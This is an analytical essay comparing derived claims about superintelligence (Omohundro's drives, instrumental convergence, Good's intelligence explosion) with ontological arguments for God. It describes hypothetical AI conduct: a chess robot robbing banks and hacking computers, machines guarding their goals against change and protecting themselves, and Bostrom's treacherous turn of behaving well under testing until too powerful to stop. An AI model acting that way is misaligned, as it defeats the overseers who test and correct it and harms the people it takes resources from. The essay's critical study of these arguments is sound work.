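# Deriving a superintelligence's behaviour from the definition of ideal rationality

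## What ideal rationality means and how behaviour is derived from it

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet, so philosophers and computer scientists have often reasoned about its behaviour by defining a perfectly rational agent, working out what that agent would do, and concluding that a superintelligence would do the same.

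Acquiring resources is the standard example. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy, matter or computing power, and a perfectly rational agent takes the best available means to its goals. So a superintelligence will acquire resources, whatever its goals are. The computer scientist Omohundro (2013) made nearly this argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrating it with a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its aim gives it no reason to avoid theft, so Omohundro concluded that it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

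Ideal rationality is perfect conformity to a stated standard of belief and choice. A derived claim is a claim, inferred from a definition of ideal rationality, about how a superintelligence would behave. For example, Omohundro expected rational machines to protect themselves from damage, guard their goals against change and redesign themselves to work better. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

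The resource argument depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it serves another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point (*Instrumental Convergence*, online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

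Bostrom wanted a way to predict the behaviour of a mind whose final goal might be as strange as counting grains of sand. If designers can reliably give a machine a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy the machine from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Even a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goals can use convergent instrumental goals to predict some of its behaviour. Bostrom thought this method was more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise the means that would serve their goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compared the situation to playing against a very strong chess program. A weaker player cannot predict the program's moves but can predict with great confidence who will win.

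### Preferences, utility and expected utility

"The best means" is a vague phrase when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, makes it exact. The theory starts from preferences, which are an agent's comparisons of options by its own standards. A utility function then assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

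Numbers that record only the order of preference cannot settle a choice between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and gives the second gamble the higher average.

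John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier suggestion by Frank Ramsey, used lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Then ask what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, the traveller would find exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, because (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75. That sum is the expected utility of the lottery. In general, for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and utilities u₁, u₂ and so on:

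EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option for which this sum is highest. The traveller might have to choose between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 and Bangkok has 0.75, so a maximiser takes the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff falls to 60%, a maximiser chooses Bangkok. Changing the scale doesn't change these choices. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4 and the 80% ticket 4.2. Utilities therefore represent only the relative strength of one agent's preferences. Two travellers with identical utilities might still care to very different degrees, since one might long to visit Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

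Outside lotteries, agents rarely know the odds. Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by proving that, under certain conditions, an agent's preferences determine both a utility function and probabilities that represent its beliefs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accordingly define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. They point out that such an agent need not be omniscient. For example, a perfectly rational mountaineer can set out on good evidence that the weather will hold and still meet a storm.

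Some writers have had a more demanding ideal in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the "economic man" of older economic models as having complete information about his options and perfect foresight of their consequences. He would foresee a storm and avoid it. A derivation that begins with "a perfectly rational agent" can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on whether its author means this agent or a less demanding ideal.

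### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

It is not obvious that a rational agent should rank gambles by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported the rule by deriving it from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. This is easy to accept when the options are two investment portfolios, but harder when they are, for example, two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Transitivity means that if the agent finds, say, Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, it also finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam.

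Continuity requires that whenever an agent ranks one outcome between two others, the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and some lottery over the better and the worse. It follows that no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a modest gain. Many people reject this when the terrible outcome is their own death and the gain is $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

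Independence means that what two gambles have in common does not affect the choice between them. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. The traveller should then prefer a coin toss that gives Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails to one that gives Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails, because tails leads to Amsterdam either way.

The theorem shows that, for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An agent can fit this pattern without calculating expected utilities, and whether real agents must fit it is disputed. The theorem constrains how preferences fit together, but not what the agent cares about, which may be chess, paperclips or the welfare of strangers. Gustafsson (2022),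 in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls expected utility theory a structural requirement, and takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

### Three meanings of "rational"

In everyday speech and in much writing about AI, "rational" can mean three different things: choosing good means to one's ends, having preferences and beliefs that are consistent with one another, or having the right ends.

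A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates having good ends from having consistent attitudes and effective means. A madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and knows that he will do so if and only if he forms the intention to press a certain button. If he forms it, his attitudes are consistent and his means are effective. Philosophers who think that reasons come from an agent's desires have to say that he should form the intention, while those who think that reasons come from what is independently valuable can deny it.

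An agent can also be consistent without taking good means to its ends, and it can do well without being consistent. Someone who wants a gin and tonic, and who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, is consistent in intending to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but won't get a gin and tonic by doing so. Bostrom observed that an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent may do quite well. A bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guaranteed a loss, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little and saves itself the effort of making its beliefs consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open puzzle whether consistency and preferring the means to one's ends are a single requirement, as the representation theorems of decision theory can suggest. There are many ways to have consistent preferences, and perhaps not all of them amount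 to preferring the means to one's ends.

Decision theory does not judge an agent's ends. Bostrom also left ends out of his definition of "intelligence", which he used to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and claimed only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he might plan flawlessly to satisfy his odd preferences.

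Many philosophers now make a similar distinction. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives one motive for it, which is that without something like this distinction, merely having an immoral attitude might give a person reasons to adopt more of them. Predictions about machines can go wrong if "rational" changes meaning partway through the argument. An argument that starts from a consistent maximiser needs a further premise to conclude that the machine has good ends. If the definition already includes good ends, the argument may not apply to an extremely capable machine, because such a machine could fail to meet the definition.

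### From a definition to a prediction

Laid out in order, the resource argument has three steps, and other derived claims follow the same plan:

1. A definition: a perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility.
2. A conditional claim: if anything is a perfectly rational agent with certain goals, beliefs and options, it acquires resources.
3. A prediction: a superintelligent machine that someone builds will acquire resources.

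Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of the conditional claim as a theorem. Their model divides a universe into regions. At each moment the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among them, and the resources it commits to a region limit what it can do there. It follows a plan that maximizes the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. Suppose the agent values all states of one region equally, and that region offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it used, much as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that went into making it. If the agent can use the new resources to achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

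The proof is short. A plan that takes nothing from the region can do no better than the best result available without the region's resources. Some other plan takes those resources and does better than that, so the plan that takes nothing is not optimal.

This reasoning does not depend on observation, so it would hold even in a universe without machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged this by describing their result as confirming Omohundro's intuitions "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Using the theorem to predict a machine's behaviour requires knowing the machine's goals, what its surroundings offer, and how closely it resembles the agent in the model.

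The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on what the machine cares about. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about goals, that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of them, and a claim about agents, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Expected utility theory can easily include those values in the utility function, and the best plan for an agent that has them may well involve no robberies. The chess robot robs banks because Omohundro gave it a utility function that contains only chess, and the theorem makes a similar assumption when it requires the agent to be indifferent to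 the region. Whether a real machine would resemble the robot or Thorstad depends on how people design and train it, so Thorstad argues that a prediction of dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about a system's architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environment.

Another difficulty is that a real machine may not resemble the model closely enough. Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so by Russell and Subramanian's definition a perfectly rational agent can exist only in a trivial environment. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may need 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that literal maximisation is impossible in any realistic setting. The agent in their model knows exactly how each action will change each region, which is more than the definition of perfect rationality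 requires and far more than any machine will know. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates a maximiser would very probably strip the same region of resources if it could work out how. This conjecture is reasonable, but the theorem does not cover approximate maximisers, and they concede that their model is not suited to analysing when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way.

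## Ontological arguments for God, and four tests taken from the objections

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists by reasoning alone, usually starting from a definition or concept of a perfect being. Anselm of Canterbury wrote the first and best-known one in 1078, and philosophers have criticised such arguments ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* recounts Bertrand Russell's remark that it is easier to feel sure they fail than to find the mistake.

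Like ontological arguments for God, derived claims about superintelligence start from a definition of something perfect. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared Anselm's argument with one of these claims, that an intelligent machine could design a still more intelligent one. How far the objections to ontological arguments apply to such claims depends on what each objection shows.

### Three arguments from perfection

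Anselm defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. In chapter 2 of the *Proslogion*, which Fordham's *Anselm on God's Existence* gives in translation, he argued against the "fool" of the Psalms, who says in his heart that there is no God:

1. The fool understands the phrase "a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one", so this being exists at least in his mind.
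2. If it exists only in his mind, he can conceive of it as existing in reality too.
3. Existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the mind alone.
4. So if the being existed only in his mind, he could conceive of something greater than it, which contradicts the definition.
5. Therefore the being exists in reality.

Anselm explained existence in the mind with the example of a painter who has a picture in mind before painting it and does not yet believe that it exists. It is unclear how much this kind of existence involves. People also understand the phrase "the really existent tallest inhabitant of Mars", but nobody would conclude from this that there are Martians.

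René Descartes published a shorter argument in 1641. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Ontological Argument* sets out its usual form:

1. I have an idea of a supremely perfect being, which is a being with every perfection.
2. Necessary existence is a perfection.
3. Therefore a supremely perfect being exists.

Descartes used "necessary existence" to mean existing by one's own power and depending on nothing else. He believed that people find the idea of God within themselves, and did not think he had simply chosen a definition. He also believed that whatever people clearly and distinctly perceive in the idea of a thing is true of that thing. He thought geometry worked the same way, since anyone who carefully examines the idea of a triangle can discover that its angles add up to two right angles.

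Alvin Plantinga's 1974 version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* explains it with two definitions. A being is maximally excellent in a world if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect there. It is maximally great if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. Suppose a maximally great being is possible. Then at least one possible world contains such a being, and by definition that being is maximally excellent in every possible world, including the actual one, so it exists.

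### The perfect island

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier and a contemporary of Anselm's, replied to him in *In Behalf of the Fool*. He imagined someone telling him about a lost island with more riches and delicacies than any inhabited country. He would easily understand the description. The speaker would then argue that the island must exist, because it is already in Gaunilo's mind and would be less excellent than any real country if it existed only there. Gaunilo said he would not know who was the greater fool, himself if he accepted this proof or the speaker for offering it.

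This is a parody argument, one that copies the form of another argument and reaches an absurd or contrary conclusion. If the island argument fails, Anselm's fails too, unless one of its premises is true of God but false of islands.

Anselm thought there was such a difference. He promised to find the lost island for anyone who could make his reasoning fit anything other than the greatest conceivable being. In his view, anything that does not exist but could exist might begin to exist, whereas nobody can conceive of the greatest conceivable being as having a beginning. Plantinga replied instead that islands have no intrinsic maximum. However good an island is, one more palm tree would make it better, so "the greatest conceivable island" makes no more sense than "the largest whole number". Knowledge does have a maximum, because nobody could know more than every truth. The philosopher C. D. Broad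 had made a similar distinction between proper fractions, which can never exceed 1, and lengths or temperatures, which in his view have no upper limit.

Plantinga's reply is not very convincing. Adding palm trees eventually crowds an island and makes it worse. An excellent island has to balance many good features, and nobody knows in advance that there is no best balance. The parody also doesn't need an island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using the highest conceivable score on a test with a maximum score instead. Everyone understands that description, but no one would infer from it that a student has earned full marks.

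Gaunilo's parody shows that something is wrong with Anselm's argument without showing which step is wrong. This is useful when key terms, such as "greater" and "exists in the mind", are too vague for anyone to refute a particular premise. But a parody counts only against the formulation it copies, and a defender can always try another.

### If there is a triangle, it has three angles

Another of Gaunilo's complaints does identify a faulty step. He said that Anselm should first have proved that a being greater than all others exists, and only then worked out what else must be true of it. The Dutch theologian Johannes Caterus made the same complaint about Descartes in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, using the example of an "existing lion". Existence is essential to this concept, since without it the concept would just be "lion", but that doesn't mean any lion has to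 exist. Caterus argued that the concept of a supremely perfect being may likewise include existence, but it does not follow that anything in the world matches the concept.

Descartes replied that the mind had put "existing lion" together and could take it apart by thinking of a lion that does not exist. He thought that nobody who understood triangles could separate a triangle from the sum of its angles in this way, and that nobody could separate a supremely powerful being from existence either. Such a being, he argued, could exist by its own power, and whatever can exist by its own power always exists. This test for invented ideas is hard to apply. Descartes himself used a triangle inscribed in a square as an example of something the mind can take apart, then conceded that the combined figure has a nature as unchangeable as the triangle's. For example, the square always has at least twice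 the area of the triangle.

Immanuel Kant's objection works even if Descartes was right about which ideas people invent. In "The Impossibility of an Ontological Proof of the Existence of God", a section of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant considered the statement that a triangle has three angles. This is necessarily true, but it means only that if there is a triangle, it has three angles. Accepting the triangle and rejecting its angles is contradictory, but rejecting both is not. Likewise, "God is omnipotent" is necessarily true because any God would have to be omnipotent, but someone who says "There is no God" rejects God and the omnipotence together, without contradiction. Kant said this holds for any property in the concept, so putting existence into the concept doesn't help prove that God exists.

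A defender can answer that God is the one exception, a being whose non-existence would be a contradiction. Kant anticipated this answer and said it assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. Defining God as having every perfection shows at most that God exists by definition. An atheist can agree that the definition includes existence and still maintain that nothing meets the definition.

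### Existence as a property

Kant's most famous objection is that existence is not a "real predicate", meaning that saying a thing exists adds nothing to its concept. A hundred real thalers (silver coins) contain no more coins than a hundred possible ones, although only the real ones make their owner richer. If existence did add something, what existed would always differ slightly from what people had conceived. The philosopher Norman Malcolm illustrated the point by noting that a future house will be better if it has insulation, but it is hard to see what it would mean to say that it will be better if it exists.

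Malcolm nevertheless thought that necessary existence was a real property and a good one to have. He compared it to sturdiness in dishes, since dishes that need gentle handling are worse than otherwise identical ones that do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if nothing in the actual world could break a dish, the dish would gain nothing from being unbreakable in every other possible world. It is not obvious that God would gain anything from existing in those worlds either.

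Philosophers still disagree about how strong Kant's objection is and whom he aimed it at. For example, Proops (2013) argues that Kant directed it only at Gottfried Leibniz and that it succeeds against him. But an atheist can answer Descartes without settling whether existence is a property, because the point about triangles is enough and depends on fewer disputed assumptions.

### Whether a perfect being is possible

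Leibniz thought that Descartes's argument was incomplete because Descartes had not shown that the idea of a supremely perfect being is coherent. To fill this gap, Leibniz argued that perfections are simple and unanalysable, so nobody can demonstrate that any two of them conflict. He concluded that a single being could have them all.

Kant rejected this reasoning because a concept can be free of contradiction without describing anything that could really exist. Broad showed how a conflict might arise even among properties that seem compatible. Suppose there are exactly three good properties, and any two can occur together, but only without the third. Three different beings could then each have two of the properties. None of these beings could be surpassed, and no being could have all three properties. Critics have suspected a real conflict of this kind between perfect justice, which gives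 people exactly the punishment they deserve, and perfect mercy, which gives at least some people less than they deserve.

*Maximal God*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Yujin Nagasawa's proposal for avoiding such conflicts. He starts with the greatest possible being and attributes to it the most impressive set of properties that are consistent with one another. If justice and mercy conflict, the being has whichever combination is best. This makes the concept much easier to satisfy but less informative. To know whether the being is perfectly merciful, we now have to find out which combinations are possible.

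Plantinga's argument depends entirely on the premise that a maximally great being is possible. An opponent can reverse the argument by starting from the premise that possibly there is no such being. If so, at least one possible world lacks a maximally great being. But by definition, such a being would exist in every world if it existed in any, so it exists in none and is impossible. Both arguments are valid in S5, a standard system of modal logic in which whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□p → □p). Their premises cannot both be true, and neither looks more plausible than the other to someone who has not already made up their mind about God.

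"Possibly there is" and "possibly there is not" exclude each other here, as they can in arithmetic. A person who has not done the division might say that 1,009 is possibly prime and possibly not prime. Both remarks are correct if "possibly" means "for all I know". But a prime number could not have failed to be prime, so if "possibly" means "it could really have been the case", one of the remarks is false, and we have to do the arithmetic to find out which. Defenders of the modal argument therefore look for a "symmetry breaker", an independent reason to accept one premise over the other.

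Plantinga claimed only that it is rational to accept his premise, and therefore rational to accept his conclusion that God exists. This is more modest than claiming a proof, but it has the same weakness, because people who think it irrational to believe in God will usually think it irrational to accept the premise.

### Perfect being theology

Most derived claims about AI are about how a system would behave, not whether one will exist. Omohundro argued that a chess robot would rob banks, but he did not try to prove from the definition of rationality that someone would build one. People who expect superintelligence generally give other reasons, such as the rate at which machines are improving, so it would be unfair to accuse them of defining it into existence.

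Their reasoning is closer to what Anselm did after arguing that God exists. He used the same definition to conclude that God is omnipotent, merciful, just, unchangeable and eternal. Philosophers now call this method perfect being theology. It derives God's attributes from the principle that God is the greatest possible being.

In *The greatest possible being* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Speaks argues that this project fails. He explains the main difficulty in a shorter paper about a method that Brian Leftow has defended. Leftow decides whether God has an attribute by asking whether God would be greater with it or without it. He applied the method to the claim that God is responsible for whatever explains necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. A being would seem more powerful if even these truths did not limit its power, so Leftow concluded that the claim was probably true.

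Speaks argues in *The Method of Perfect Being Theology* that the comparison does not support this conclusion. A runner who could outrun light would be faster than one who could not, but it does not follow that the fastest possible runner can outrun light. Leftow needs the further premise that God could be responsible for the explanations of necessary truths. But this claim about God, like many others, is necessarily true if it is possible. The further premise is therefore equivalent to the conclusion, and anyone who knew it was true could reach the conclusion without thinking about greatness.

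Leftow's method does no better when God could either have or lack an attribute. If the attribute makes God greater, God is less great in the possible worlds where God lacks it, yet God is supposed to be the greatest possible being in every world. If the attribute makes no difference to God's greatness, the method doesn't settle whether God has it.

Speaks considers two repairs. The first is to replace "greatest possible being" with "greatest conceivable being". If "conceivable" means only that a claim does not contradict formal logic, it is conceivable that God could draw a circle with unequal radii, so the greatest conceivable being would have to be able to do the impossible. Stricter definitions bring "conceivable" so close to "possible" that the original difficulty returns. The second repair is to look for properties that improve anything that could have them. A healthy nervous system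 seems to be such a property, because a being with one is better off than an otherwise similar being with a faulty one, but few theologians would conclude that God has a nervous system.

Kvanvig (2019) suggests a limited defence of the method in a review of Speaks's book, *The Greatest Possible Being*. When two claims are equivalent but one is easier to know, the easier one can serve as evidence for the other. For example, a mathematician might prove a theorem by proving an equivalent statement. This defence helps only if there is a separate reason to believe that God could have the attribute, and Kvanvig considers its scope small.

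The review also recounts a story in which there is no God, the basketball player Michael Jordan is the greatest being that exists, and, contrary to what most people think, nothing could have been different from how it is. Jordan would then be the greatest possible being. The phrase "greatest possible being" therefore need not describe something magnificent, although it sounds as if it must. How magnificent the being is depends on what is possible, which the phrase doesn't specify.

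### What carries over to machines

Some objections to ontological arguments have little bearing on AI. Nobody lists existence among the abilities of a superintelligence, so it does not matter much whether existence is a property. The reversed modal argument does not carry over either, because it applies only to things that must exist if they are possible. A superintelligent machine might be possible but never exist, for example because nobody funds it. Engineers can also build machines and observe what they do, which theologians cannot do with a perfect being.

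Ideal rationality is also much more precisely defined than greatness. Theologians disagree about which properties make a being greater and how to weigh them against one another. Expected utility theory specifies exactly what a perfectly rational agent does, given its beliefs, preferences and options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could therefore prove a theorem about resources, whereas Leftow could only appeal to what seems more impressive.

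Kant's point about triangles applies here too. The theorem about ideally rational agents is true in the same way as the statement that triangles have three angles, and whether any machine resembles the agent in the theorem is a separate question. The instantiation gap is the gap between what a concept contains and the claim that some real thing fits it. A prediction about superintelligence has to cross this gap even if everyone agrees that someone will build a superintelligence, because a machine could far outperform humans without conforming perfectly to any standard of rational choice.

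Theorems about ideal objects are sometimes easy to apply to real ones. A surveyor can use theorems about triangles to measure a field whose edges are only roughly straight, because slightly crooked edges produce only slightly wrong results. Someone who applies a theorem about ideal agents to a real machine needs a similar reason to think that small departures from the ideal cause only small differences in behaviour.

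Leibniz's demand also applies here, in a modified form. The standards in a definition of ideal rationality might conflict with one another, like Broad's three properties, or they might be consistent but require more computation than any machine could perform. A defender can follow Nagasawa and define the ideal agent as the best agent that could exist, but must then find out what could exist before saying much about how the agent would behave.

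### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

The debate about AI risk also resembles another part of the philosophy of religion. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a common response to the problem of evil. Some atheists argue that terrible suffering often seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to make this inference, because God may have reasons they cannot understand.

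Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn". Critics of Bostrom had proposed testing a machine in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly machine might behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop. In both debates, one side appeals to a being's superior intelligence to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher acknowledges that God, unlike Bostrom's machine, is supposed to be maximally intelligent and to have created everything, and that sceptical theists are explaining away apparent evil, whereas Bostrom was explaining away apparent goodness.

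Critics say that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child tied to a tree cannot be sure that helping would be right, since the child's suffering might serve some unknown good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could have similarly far-reaching consequences, because a machine that can hide its intentions can also hide its intelligence, so a dangerous one might already exist. He offers two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the idea is absurd and people should trust careful testing, as they do with other technology. The other is that Bostrom was right, and people should be even more worried than he was and stop AI research altogether.

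His comparison concerns what a machine's good behaviour can reveal about its goals, not what can be derived from a definition. It becomes relevant to derivation when someone defends a derived claim against contrary evidence. If any well-behaved machine could be pretending, then no observation of good behaviour can count against the claim, which depends entirely on whether the derivation is sound. The charge of absurdity also weakens if researchers find machines that do behave differently when they believe they are being tested.

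### Four tests for a derived claim

The objections can serve as tests. For example, suppose someone argues that a perfect chess player would win every game because it would always make the best move.

1. *Does the claim cross the instantiation gap?* A program that beats every human may still make mistakes, so a fact about perfect players might not be true of the program. A derived claim passes this test if there is evidence that real systems fit the definition, or a reason to think that systems which nearly fit it behave in nearly the same way. A claim that fails may still be true as a conditional claim about ideal agents.

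2. *Does a parody succeed?* Let two perfect players play each other. The same argument implies that both of them win, which is impossible, so the argument must be faulty. A parody of a derived claim succeeds if its premises are as plausible as the original ones and its conclusion is absurd or contradicts the original conclusion. To defeat the parody, a defender has to find a premise that holds in the original argument and fails in the parody. That premise then becomes part of the case for the claim, and it needs support of its own.

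3. *Can anything satisfy the definition?* Under rules that bring every game to an end, each chess position has at least one best move, so a player that always finds one is logically possible. It does not follow that anyone could build a computer fast enough to be that player. The assumption that the thing defined is coherent and could exist is the possibility premise. A derived claim needs the premise to be true in a sense that matches its conclusion, so a prediction about machines needs an agent that a physical machine could be, or could at least come close to being.

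4. *Is the conclusion trivial, or does it depend on an unstated premise?* If "perfect" means "wins every game", then it is trivial that a perfect player wins every game, and the real question is whether such a player could exist. If "perfect" means "always makes the best move", the conclusion needs the further premise that the opponent will make a mistake or start from a losing position. Speaks found a similar choice in perfect being theology, where the argument either left a gap or included a premise equivalent to its conclusion. A derived claim about superintelligence can depend in the same way on premises about what the machine wants, what it believes and what it is able to do, and it is only as well supported as those premises are.

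## It would design a better machine than itself

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that such a machine could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

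Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already made a version of this argument without the definition. He said that once someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", people could put it to work on a better one, and an explosion would "clearly" occur. The philosopher David Chalmers later examined the 1965 version closely. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies some steps that Good left out. With those steps added, the argument runs as follows:

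1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself.
6. The better machine could design a still better one, and so on.
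7. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the definition, but it is ambiguous. A machine might surpass human engineers only in speed, producing in an hour designs that would take them a year. That isn't enough for step 5, which requires the machine's best designs to be better than the best human designs, including the design of the machine itself.

If "surpasses" has this stronger meaning, step 5 is valid but close to trivial. Suppose people built the best possible machine. It could not design a better one, so it would not surpass its makers as a designer. By Good's definition it would not be ultraintelligent, however brilliant it was at everything else. So calling a human-built machine ultraintelligent in this sense already assumes that a better machine is possible. Defining a "perfect" chess player as one who wins every game raises the same problem.

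Good gave no argument for step 6. Call the first ultraintelligent machine A and the machine it designs B. A can improve on its own design because A is a better designer than people, and people designed A. But A designed B, so B can improve on its own design in the same way only if B is a better designer than A. The definition doesn't establish this, because it compares machines only with people. B might be better than A at mathematics or chemistry but no better at designing machines.

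### The proportionality thesis

The missing premise, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the ninth is more than twice as intelligent as the first, and the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there is no explosion. Every machine still designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

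Chalmers also gives a version that does without the word "intelligence". Let G measure some ability, such as programming, and let G′ measure the highest level of G that a system can give to something it creates. Suppose people can create a programmer that is better than they are by a factor δ, which is greater than 1. Suppose also that whenever one system exceeds another in G by some factor, it exceeds it in G′ by at least the same factor. Then, if every system creates the best successor it can, the system in generation n satisfies:

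G(n) ≥ δⁿ × G(0)

Here G(0) is the human level. This reasoning is valid, and it requires only a machine that is good at making machines, as Good's 1959 version did. But an explosion in programming ability would change the rest of the world only if other abilities grew with it. Chalmers finds such growth more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive also depends on the scale. Four successive machines might score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on one test of intelligence, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on another that uses a logarithmic scale. Only the first set of scores looks explosive. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version of that measure, so he restricts the argument to measures that roughly fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence.

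He believes in proportionality mainly because small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence because it doesn't isolate the effect of Turing's intelligence. He also relied on mathematics and engineering that others had developed over centuries.

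### Chiang's comparison with Anselm

In his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang (2021) compares Good's argument with Anselm's and says that both rely heavily on their definitions. He adds that defining an ultraintelligent machine does not give us sufficient reason to think we can build one.

That is true, but the passage Chiang quotes is about what a machine would do if someone built it, as is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The comparison with Anselm is a stronger objection to step 6, where the definition supports a conclusion only about the first machine, though it seems to support one about every later machine.

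Chiang's best example of this gap is a person with an IQ of 300 who might, at most, be able to raise other people's IQs to 200. That would be an amazing achievement, but nobody would ever get past 300. On Good's picture, this person could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, the person with 350 could raise someone's to 400, and so on. So a being can surpass every human, even at increasing intelligence, without being able to create its own superior. Good avoids this result at step 5 only because people designed his first machine, and he has no similar protection at step 6.

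Chiang also points out that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have never managed to raise anyone's from 70 to 100, although this should be easier. This is weaker evidence about machines. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it. Human reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at sex does not produce cleverer babies. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who create an intelligent machine with a learning algorithm can probably find a better algorithm.

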